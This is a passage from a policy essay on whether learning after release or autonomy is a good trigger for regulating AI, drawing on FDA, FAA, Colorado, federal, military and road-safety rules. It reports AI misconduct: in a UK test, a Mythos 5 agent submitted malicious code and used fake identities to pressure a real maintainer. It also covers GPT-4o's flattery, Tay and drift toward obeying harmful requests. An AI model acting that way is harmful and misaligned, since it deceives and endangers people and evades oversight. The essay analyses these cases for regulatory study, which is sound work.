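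This was a toy example with a limit set in the paper, but it exposes a gap in any rule that applies only when a device changes. A maker could follow its plan and release no updates while its product got worse. The FDA partly covers this gap by including real-world monitoring, where applicable, in the modification protocol. A maker with no plan would have to rely on the ordinary rules for devices already on sale.

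It is less clear how the guidance applies to persistent memory. The FDA describes continuous learning as automatic change to "the AI model", so a ventilator adviser that kept notes on its patients while its weights stayed frozen might not count. But the notes could easily affect safety, and significant changes normally need approval whether or not they count as learning, so a sensible maker would include the note-taking in its plan.

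### Learned and learning AI in aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, draws almost the same line as the FDA did in 2019. Its August 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which gets its abilities from training but stays fixed once it is in the aircraft, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing as it operates.

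Learned AI comes in definite versions that can be tested. The manufacturer can record data in flight and use it to train a better version on the ground, but each new version must go through safety assurance before it flies. The system can therefore improve only as fast as the manufacturer can show that each version is safe. The FAA regards this as both an opportunity and a constraint, because the manufacturer can find a problem quickly from flight data but must still check the fix before using it.

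An aircraft AI system that keeps learning may change between an inspector's test and the next flight. The manufacturer can't qualify every version, so it would have to show that the learning process is safe, or that something in the aircraft's surroundings would catch the system's mistakes. The FAA considers this so difficult that it treats learning systems as a research topic. For instance, a camera system used for a winter at one snowy airport might learn to disregard runway markings and then perform badly elsewhere. Approving such systems may require new regulations, perhaps with continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

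The agency also explains in a footnote that the critical difference is whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control or adapts during operation. Aviation law depends on designers taking responsibility for their designs, and that becomes harder to justify once a system has changed part of its design in service.

Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a program back to a requirement, such as "warn the pilot below 500 feet". They can't do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network, even when the weights no longer change, because no engineer chose those numbers to meet a particular requirement. The FAA expects its general regulations to work for learned AI but considers its existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate. It plans to gain experience with uses where mistakes matter less, such as experimental aircraft and small drones, before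 passenger flights.

Certification was still an open problem a year later. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) describes a panel at a business aviation convention on "clearing a path" to certifying machine learning. The panel is weak evidence about official policy, but if the industry was still looking for a way to certify machine learning in general, certifying aircraft that learn in flight was presumably further off. The FAA intends to update the roadmap periodically.

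### Colorado's exception for planned learning

Colorado's AI Act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), came closer than the federal rules to the wording of the EU's exception. It required organisations, such as lenders and employers, that used high-risk AI to assess the AI's impact every year and within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination.

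A change to a high-risk system did not count as such a modification if it met four conditions:

- the system continued to learn after its developer supplied it or after it went into use
- the change resulted from that learning
- the organisation using the system, or its contractor, had "predetermined" the change in its first impact assessment
- the technical documentation included the change

Colorado's third condition would have required an employer that bought a hiring tool to plan for the effects of the tool's learning, though the employer would probably have known much less than the developer about how the tool learned. In the EU, the provider that designed the learning process has to do this planning. Colorado's Act did require developers to hand over the information needed for an impact assessment, but only as far as was feasible, and they could withhold trade secrets.

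Like its EU counterpart, the exception may have been largely unnecessary, because a modification had to be deliberate, and it isn't obvious that a hiring tool's gradual drift as it learns from recruiters is deliberate. The exception also required less than an FDA plan does. The employer had to foresee the change and write it down, but did not have to promise that the tool would pass a particular test, and no regulator had to approve the plan. The yearly assessment was the main protection against learning that went wrong.

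Colorado's 2024 AI Act will not take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The legislature had already postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026, and X.AI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, had challenged it in court. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the court considered X.AI's request for an injunction. President Trump had also singled out the Act in a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

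Skadden considers Colorado's replacement of its 2024 AI law a likely response to the lawsuit and the executive order. Those were probably not the only causes, since CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that lawmakers had been working on revisions since 2024.

### Colorado's new rule on updates

The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that X.AI's lawsuit could delay it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "artificial intelligence system" and instead regulates "automated decision-making technology", which uses personal data and computation to produce output, such as a score or ranking, that helps people make decisions about an individual. The main duties apply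 when this output materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance or public benefits.

This definition does not require learning or inference. It would probably cover both of Poretschkin's credit scorecards, the automated one and the manual one, as well as a hand-written program that scores benefit claims. The new law therefore avoids the main gap in the European Commission's guidelines on what counts as AI.

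The exception for planned learning is gone too. An "intentional and substantial modification" is now a deliberate change that materially alters what the system is for. A separate term, "material update", covers new versions, patches and changes to model parameters or default settings, if the developer knows or should know that they are likely to materially affect the system's performance in its intended use. Developers must tell their customers about both kinds of change within a reasonable time and keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years.

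This is easier to apply than the old exception because nobody has to decide whether a change came from learning. If the vendor of the applicant screener swaps in a new model or retrains the old one, and the screener then ranks people differently, the vendor has to notify the recruitment firm. But the Colorado General Assembly adopted this notice requirement in place of the firm's duty to assess the screener's impact once a year and after a change.

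The new law could still be unclear about a tool that changes itself. If the screener had a memory, it could save a note to prefer applicants who live nearby. The developer would have released nothing and might not know the note exists. A court might decide that the note is a revision of the system and that the developer should have expected it. It might equally decide that "update" refers only to what developers release. Under that second reading, the law would require notice of a minor release that slightly shifts the rankings, but not of a note that excludes applicants from half a city.

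Rejected applicants would have some protection either way. When an automated system materially influences a decision against them, they can ask to correct false personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. These rights apply regardless of how the system came to behave as it did.

The federal government may still prevent Colorado from enforcing the new law. The President objects to state rules against algorithmic discrimination in general, which the administration regards as a threat to American competitiveness. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court.

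### AI in federal agencies

The federal government's rules for its own use of AI don't depend on learning either. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, put the strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

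A frozen model that largely determines who receives a disability benefit would be high-impact, while a keyboard that learns an official's favourite phrases would not. The same model could be high-impact in one office and exempt in another, depending on how much weight officials give to its output, so this test is closer to one based on intended use than to one based on a property of the technology.

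The memorandum requires agencies to test a high-impact system and assess its likely effects before using it, and then to keep monitoring it. The monitoring requirement applies to both frozen and learning systems. This is sensible for a benefits office, where a new form or a rise in unemployment could make a frozen model unreliable.

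## Is learning after release a good trigger?

Apart from EU machinery law, hardly any of the rules described so far use learning to decide which systems need oversight. A legislature could still have good reasons to do so, because a system that learns can become different from the version its maker tested and can pick up behaviour that nobody chose.

### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that passes its safety tests because it refuses to write malware. After release, its weights update according to what satisfies users. Many users object when it refuses, and most of them have a legitimate reason, such as testing their employer's security. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it.

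Such a change could easily be too gradual to notice. Suppose the assistant complied with 1% of harmful requests when evaluators tested it, and this share grew by a tenth every week. After 26 weeks, the assistant would comply with 1% × 1.1²⁶, or about 12%, even though no single week's increase would have looked alarming.

The safeguards around a model can also go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate their monitoring software on the version they release, so it may miss problems that emerge later. They also describe how an attacker could exploit learning by asking a long series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually shift what the system will answer.

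Developers also lose final control over a system's behavior if it keeps learning after release. At present, a developer can finish with safety training and testing, and customers receive the resulting model. If the system keeps learning, its last training comes from the customer's work, which nobody selected with safety in mind. An AI sales agent that gets good feedback for every closed deal may learn to exaggerate, much as a salesperson on commission might.

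An agent's goals could also drift. For example, the office agent might be told to ask before spending money and later conclude that this applies only to large sums. If it saves that conclusion in its notes, it will read it again the next morning, and so will any other agent that shares those notes.

This part of the case is mostly a forecast. In the memory experiments described earlier, agents became more or less competent, which is not the same as acquiring new goals. Drift is also less worrying when the lessons are in a text file that somebody can read than when they are in the weights. Wilf-Townsend, who takes the danger seriously, accepts that continual learning may be benign or may never arrive in the form he describes.

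*Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* raises a different possible reason to single out learning, which is that a hospital using a system that learns from its patients may also be conducting research on them. If so, the hospital might owe those patients the protections that research subjects get, even if learning only improves the system. But a maker that collects patient records from a frozen system to train the next version is also using patients to gain knowledge, so it is hard to see why consent should be required only when the deployed system itself learns.

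### Who answers for what a system has learned?

*The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines undermine the usual grounds for blame. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could have known what the machine would do and could have stopped it. One of the paper's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in its building. If the lift learns to do something harmful, its engineers could not have predicted it and the building's manager could not have controlled it, so it seems unfair to blame either.

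The European Parliament started from the same worry and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics asked the European Commission to propose new liability rules. The Parliament wanted, in principle, the trainer's responsibility to increase with the robot's "learning capability or autonomy" and with the length of its training. No EU law adopted this sliding scale, and it would have been difficult to apply. For example, the clerk who told the office agent about the cost-centre code was in a sense training it, but doesn't know what else it has learned.

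The resolution also listed the features of a "smart robot" and, like the AI Act's definition, treated self-learning as optional.

Wilf-Townsend gives a more current version of the problem. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent, through long use of the product, unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent who caused the change is badly placed to detect it, and the developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. Regulators currently focus on AI laboratories partly because they have both expertise and control, which continual learning would separate.

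This difficulty is real, but legislatures have dealt with similar ones. Dog owners and employers often have to pay for harm they could not have predicted, and the EU's new product liability law takes the same approach to products that learn. An injured person may not care much that compensation leaves open who deserves blame.

A more serious problem with using Matthias's argument to support this trigger is that it also applies to systems that don't learn after release. Nobody wrote the rules inside a frozen neural network, and its makers often can't predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar input. If there is a responsibility gap, it arises during development, and freezing the model before sale doesn't close it.

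### What the trigger catches

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations with people on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. The company had tested Tay with different groups of users before the release. In its apology, it said that a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked.

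A law triggered by learning would have covered Tay before its launch, since Microsoft advertised that the chatbot would get smarter as people talked to it. The tests before launch did not show how Tay would behave after learning from abusive users.

Tay is a slightly less clear example of harmful learning than its reputation suggests, because some of its most offensive posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user dictated, which involves no learning. Tay also went wrong too quickly for a duty to re-check the system to have helped. Colorado's abandoned rule, for example, would have given an organisation 90 days to assess a modified system. A learning trigger would have helped only if it had required Microsoft to limit what Tay could learn, or to have somebody watching who could switch it off.

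### Harm without learning

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a much more recent failure in one of its tests. In July 2026 it asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

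In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The human maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence that the attempt harmed anyone.

UK AISI lists four contributing factors, and learning after release isn't one of them. The agent was persistent. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it seem impossible to complete legitimately. The agent had open internet access without monitoring designed for the test. Nobody had told it to avoid deceiving people or misusing its internet access.

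Memory played a small part. The agent relied on written summaries of its earlier work, as agents usually do on long tasks because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. One agent also left messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts and files it had left behind, so experience passed between agents through a public website that nobody had set up as a memory. But one agent carried out most of the harmful actions in a single line of activity.

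A follow-up experiment suggests that the main problem was already present when Anthropic released the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the attack in a simulation after editing the agent's summary of its work. They made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

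Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's training put too much weight on finishing tasks, though they call their evidence indirect. They also gave eight models 100 simulated challenges that offered a similar temptation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Some of this difference may be misleading, because the newer Anthropic models more often recognised that their behaviour was being tested, and GPT-6 Astra usually said that its tool results were fabricated. Even so, a trigger based on learning in use would put all these models in the same category.

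Australia's Robodebt scheme involved no learning, even in development. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated calculation to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records showed only a total for the year, so the calculation spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights.

Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose their job, and claim benefits for the second half. The program would calculate their income as 26,000 ÷ 26, or A$1,000, for every fortnight of the year. They would then appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, when they had earned nothing in that time. The government sent out debt notices on this basis and largely left people to prove them wrong.

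More than 400,000 people received unlawful demands. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The formula was wrong from the start and never changed, so a rule triggered by learning would not have applied to it. Someone needed to check the formula against the law before it was used.

### When the patients change and the model does not

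A frozen model can also start well and become dangerous. The reason is easier to see in a formula for its average error at time *t*:

error(*t*) = average of loss(*f*ₜ(*x*), *y*) over the patients treated at time *t*

Here *x* stands for the facts about a patient, *f*ₜ(*x*) for the model's prediction, and *y* for the patient's actual outcome. The loss is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. Learning changes *f*ₜ, but the error also depends on which patients arrive and how their symptoms relate to their illnesses, and both of these can change even when the model is frozen.

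Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, use this kind of reasoning against the FDA's distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms, which they say misses the central risks. They name three:

- In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes. If a model is right about 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, and 80% of patients are younger, it is right 90% of the time overall. If the younger share falls to 40%, its accuracy falls to 80% without any change to its weights.
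- In concept drift, the same symptoms come to mean something different.
- Instability means that small differences in the data produce large differences in the output, so two very similar patients may get quite different advice. A model can have this fault from the start.

In 2020, the first two affected a University of Michigan hospital that used a model from Epic, a medical records company, to warn staff of sepsis. As Finlayson and colleagues describe in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the COVID-19 pandemic changed who was in hospital and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model produced so many false alerts that the hospital stopped using it that April. According to Chakraborty, similar software elsewhere underestimated patients' risk. These cases are old, as are the models, but the same reasoning applies to any frozen model whose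 surroundings change.

Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should continuously monitor how medical AI performs in the hospitals that use it, whether or not the algorithm is locked. They warn that either unnoticed updates or new types of data can lead to "large and costly mistakes", in remarks reprinted in Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*.

In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, the same four researchers (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) extend the argument to the people and institutions around a device, which can also change. A regulator might approve a device on the understanding that doctors can always overrule it. If an insurer then pays only for treatments that the device recommends, doctors will rarely overrule it, even though the software has not changed.

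They also doubt that a better algorithm always improves care. If retraining let the FDA's hypothetical intensive-care alarm sound 15 minutes before a patient became unstable, staff might start to ignore it, because nothing would seem wrong yet.

Gerke and colleagues admit that regulators lack the resources to examine every hospital in this way, and suggest starting with staff training, inspections and statistics on how doctors use each device. Another limit is that monitoring detects a problem only after the device has begun to make mistakes. With sepsis, those mistakes are also hard to count. If the alarm sounds and the patient recovers after doctors give antibiotics, nobody can be sure whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked.

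Someone who favours learning as a trigger could accept all this and reply that learning adds another source of change. That seems right, and it is a good reason to monitor learning systems more closely, but not to leave frozen systems unmonitored.

### Spam filters and keyboards

Many systems that keep learning after release are nearly harmless. A simple spam filter, for example, counts how often each word appears in messages that users report as junk. If "crypto" appears in 4% of junk and 1% of other mail, and there are equal amounts of each, a message containing the word has a 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%, chance of being junk. If the figure for junk rises to 9% after a week of new reports, the chance becomes 90%. Every report changes the filter slightly. Without these updates, it would soon be useless because spammers change their wording.

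A predictive keyboard that learns from its users may become ten million slightly different keyboards on ten million phones. Assessing each one would be impractical, and a single assessment would cover only the keyboard as released. Wilf-Townsend expects the same problem with large models that learn from individual users. There would be at least as many models as users, which he thinks could end model-by-model regulation of AI.

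Keyboards and spam filters can do some damage, for instance when a filter hides a job offer, but few people would want a regulator to spend its time on them while a program like Robodebt goes unexamined. Regulators could exempt learning systems with trivial uses, much as EU machinery law requires an outside assessment only when the learning part performs a safety function. The choice of which systems to oversee would then depend more on their use than on whether they learn.

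### Learning by release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI's standard evaluations and its trials with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

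ChatGPT's users had, in effect, helped teach it to flatter them. But the weights changed only when OpenAI trained and released a new version. The update therefore falls outside the levels of continual learning that Pacchiardi and colleagues define, and a law limited to systems that learn in use would not cover it.

This suggests an easy way to avoid such a law. A company whose model updates automatically could collect feedback all day, train a new version overnight, and have an employee approve it each morning. Customers would hardly notice the difference. Cursor already updates its coding assistant more than once a day, for ordinary commercial reasons.

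A maker could also avoid the law by moving the memory outside whatever the law covers. A law about a "model" that learns would not cover the office agent, whose model is frozen. If the law were extended to the product, the maker could remove the memory feature and let customers connect another company's notes app or an ordinary shared folder. The agents in the UK test shared information through GitHub even though nobody had connected a memory for them.

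### Reasons to stay frozen

Regulation can discourage makers from correcting their products. Gerke and colleagues expected the FDA's rules in 2020 to do this, because each review of a changed device costs money. Proposing an update also suggests that the current version has a fault, which is awkward if the agency then delays or refuses the correction.

A trigger based on learning would strengthen this incentive, because a maker could avoid all the extra duties by switching learning off. The makers of a sepsis model might then leave it frozen while its patients changed. Sometimes freezing is the right decision, as with software that flies an aircraft, or an agent whose notes are making it worse. But the maker should base that decision on evidence about safety, and a rule that attaches far fewer duties to one option will distort it.

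The FDA's predetermined change control plans reduce the problem for changes that a maker can foresee, but they don't remove it. A rule that required a new assessment after any change would create much the same incentive, so this objection counts against other triggers as well as learning.

### A broader definition of learning

Defenders of the trigger can answer many of these objections by defining learning broadly. The law could cover lessons stored in memory as well as changes to weights. It could also cover retraining on users' data, even if a developer reviews and releases each new version. A definition this broad would deal with most of the evasion, but it would have drawbacks.

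| Case | Automatic changes to weights only | Weights or memory | Weights, memory or retraining on users' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Office agent with notes | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Mythos 5's attack in the UK test | Not covered | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Michigan's sepsis model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
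| Robodebt | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Keyboard that learns slang | Depends on its design | Covered | Covered |
| Chatbot that remembers a birthday | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

The broader definitions are an improvement because they cover the office agent and the GPT-4o update, but they also cover a large part of the software industry. Memory features are already widely used, and shops, search engines and video sites have long retrained their systems on what customers click. An agency with a few hundred staff could not examine all of these carefully, and would have to choose among them by some property other than learning after release.

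If the definition also included in-context learning, the law would cover Mythos 5, which used its own summaries throughout the attack, but it would cover nearly every chatbot too. Even the broadest of these definitions would not cover Robodebt or the sepsis model.

A defender of the learning trigger could count only changes that materially affect safety, which would exclude the keyboard and birthday examples. But a regulator applying that rule would mainly be judging how much the system had changed, and it is not obvious why a change should matter less when it comes from a new tool or a new model than when it comes from learning.

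### Learning on the five tests

Learning does better as a reason to re-check a system than as a reason to oversee it in the first place.

| Test | Deciding which systems to oversee | Deciding when to re-check them |
|---|---|---|
| Does it track harm? | Poorly | Partly, since learning is one of several causes of change |
| Can anyone observe it before harm occurs? | Usually | Only with regular testing |
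| Is it hard to evade? | No, unless the definition is very broad | No, for the same reason |
| Does it stay valid over time? | Less and less, as more products gain memory | Yes, for changes that come from learning |
| Does it point to someone able to act? | Usually the maker | Sometimes nobody |

An inspector can generally tell from a product's design whether it stores lessons or updates its weights, though not always. The agents in Irregular's experiments, for example, retrained their own model during routine maintenance. It is much harder to predict what a system will learn, as Microsoft discovered. To find out, a regulator would have to test several copies of the product at intervals.

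The category also keeps growing, because a vendor can add persistent memory to a chatbot in a single update. Knowing that a product learns after release was useful to a regulator when only a few unusual products did, but it becomes less useful as more products gain memory.

The maker is normally the best party to hold responsible, because it designs how the system learns and can limit what the system stores or restore an earlier version. Holding the maker responsible becomes difficult if customers run the system on their own computers, because the maker may not be able to see what those copies have learned. Wilf-Townsend points out that monitoring individual copies could also threaten privacy. To find out what the office agent had learned in six months, an assessor would have to read its notes, including those about employees' mistakes.

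## Is autonomy a better trigger?

An autonomy trigger would cover some systems that a learning trigger misses, such as the agent that attacked a real software project during the UK test. The main argument for it is that a person who reviews each action can stop a mistake before it does any damage. Without that review, the mistake takes effect immediately, and the system may build on it.

Suppose the office agent takes 120 actions an hour and gets 1% of them wrong. A manager who checks its work every hour will find about one bad action that has already taken effect, while one who checks once per eight-hour day will find nearly ten. Mistakes also add up within a task. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one wrong step spoils the result, the agent will complete 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its 50-step tasks, but only 13% of its 200-step tasks. A reviewer who corrected half of the wrong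 steps would raise those figures to 78% and 37%.

### Design, permissions and use

A law would have to specify whose decisions make a system autonomous. Suppose the office agent's maker designed it to ask before spending more than €100, but the firm that bought it raised the limit to €5,000, and the manager who approves larger orders clicks "yes" without reading them. The agent is fairly restricted by design, much freer under the firm's permissions, and almost unsupervised in use. A regulator who read only the manual would think somebody checks every purchase over €100.

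The EU's definition of AI avoids this difficulty by requiring so little autonomy that almost any automated software qualifies. A trigger for heavier duties needs to distinguish between degrees of autonomy, and researchers have proposed many scales for doing so. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role.

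| Level | The user's role | How the office agent would order paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who plans the work and makes the decisions | A clerk fills in the form, and the agent suggests the reference code when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the work and can take over at any time | The agent compares prices while the clerk drafts the order, and each can edit the other's work. |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives advice and preferences but can't take over directly | The agent plans the order and asks which wholesaler the firm prefers. |
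| 4 | Approver, who helps only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential | The agent prepares everything and asks for a yes or no before paying. |
| 5 | Observer, who can read the logs and switch the agent off | The agent orders paper whenever stocks run low. |

In this framework, a developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can be at level 1 if it has to wait for instructions, and a weak one can be at level 5 if its task is simple. Autonomy is also separate from the range of tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day unsupervised is highly autonomous even if its only tool is a calculator.

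Two features of the scale would cause problems if a statute used it. Feng and colleagues count other AI systems as possible users, so an agent could be at level 4 because a second agent approves its actions, with no human involved. The names of the levels are also easy to confuse with those in other scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, in which the "consultant" at level 2 is the AI, and it acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, at level 3, and the agent is in charge of the work.

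They suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find the level, an evaluator would first run the agent without help, then add approvals, advice and finally closer collaboration until the agent succeeded often enough. An agent that passed unaided would be at level 5.

This test would partly measure capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. Anthropic's vending-machine agent ran a shop largely by itself and lost money. An evaluator might give it a low autonomy level because it needed help to succeed, even though it got little. That would be the wrong result for oversight, since an incompetent agent that runs unsupervised is more worrying than a competent one.

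### How long and how freely agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best evidence about how agents are used. It covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and nearly a million actions by agents that its customers built. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. At the 99.9th percentile, these stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

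METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. METR measured difficulty by how long a task would take a person, and tested the model without human help, while Anthropic measured how long the agent actually ran. Anthropic still concludes that people gave its models less freedom than the models could handle. The agent's longest runs also grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so better models are probably not the only cause.

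Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they got used to it. By default, it asks for approval of each action. New users switched on automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, and those who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. An AI product can therefore become more autonomous without any change to the product or its manual.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users had moved from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agent, but the argument is reasonable for software, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Interruptions alone don't show that users caught the mistakes that mattered, and Anthropic acknowledges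 that experienced users may have been attempting harder tasks.

Anthropic also had Claude rate groups of similar actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10, for both autonomy and risk. These are some of the groups at the extremes:

| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
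| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Checking that computer systems were running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Planting hidden code to steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The ratings are rough and describe single actions rather than whole jobs. Anthropic also suspects that many of the riskiest actions, such as stealing keys, were security tests. Even so, a rule based only on autonomy would rank the program that checks computers well above the one that moves chemicals.

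### Oversight in proportion to autonomy

The AI Act uses autonomy as one factor in deciding how strict oversight should be. Article 14(3) requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be in proportion to its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the customer to take, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

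The Act doesn't define levels of autonomy or say how much oversight each one needs. Gardhouse and colleagues think its approach is ill-suited to systems intended to work largely without people. If an agent sorted job applications overnight, requiring a recruiter to approve each decision would remove most of the reason for buying it. A stop button and a morning review would preserve the benefit, but the agent might reject several hundred people before anyone checked its decisions. Under Article 14(3), the provider chooses between such arrangements, at least at first.

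### Weapons that select their own targets

American military policy comes closer to using autonomy as a trigger in its own right. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon meets the definition even if an operator can override it. A homing missile that an operator fires at a chosen tank does not qualify, because a person selected the target.

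Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military can use them. But the directive exempts some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as those that shoot at incoming missiles during a sudden attack on a crewed ship. Such a weapon may select targets faster than any person could. It is exempt because of what it defends and what it shoots at, so even under this directive, autonomy alone doesn't determine whether a weapon needs senior review.

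After a weapon's initial operational tests, the directive also requires tests of any further change to make sure that critical safety features still work, and additional tests of each new or revised "operating state". This rule doesn't mention machine learning, but it is broad enough to cover a drone that has learned to recognise a new kind of vehicle. Autonomy helps determine who must review a weapon, but the weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those that officials approved.

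These rules date from January 2023 and may not last much longer. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The new version was still pending in the week of the deadline, when the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI mandate* urged the Pentagon to do more than refine definitions.

Definitions are still a problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to cover the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Suppose software finds and ranks fifty targets and an officer approves the list in a minute. The missiles would count as only semi-autonomous because an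 operator formally selected their targets, even though the software did most of the selecting.

### The driver who only watches

In road safety, some legal duties depend on a car's level of autonomy. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving systems into levels 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when asked. At level 4, it needs no driver within its operating area.

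California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at level 3 automation. For years, companies testing such vehicles had to report collisions within ten days, and report annually how often the system had disengaged or a test driver had taken over. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its "Full Self-Driving" software was level 2 because the driver was always responsible, so it did not file these reports for customers' cars. Waymo's test cars were covered even with a safety driver, because Waymo intended them to drive without one eventually. If the drivers of a Tesla and a Waymo test car had each taken over during the same turn, only Waymo would have had to report it.

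In 2025 the department proposed replacing the annual reports with fuller ones covering events such as system failures and stranded cars, but kept the boundary at level 3. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law, whereas at level 2 the driver gets the ticket.

Federal rules cover both kinds of system but require more crash reporting for the more automated kind. Under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025, makers of level 2 systems had to report serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or set off an airbag. Makers of more automated systems also had to report crashes that caused only property damage above $1,000.

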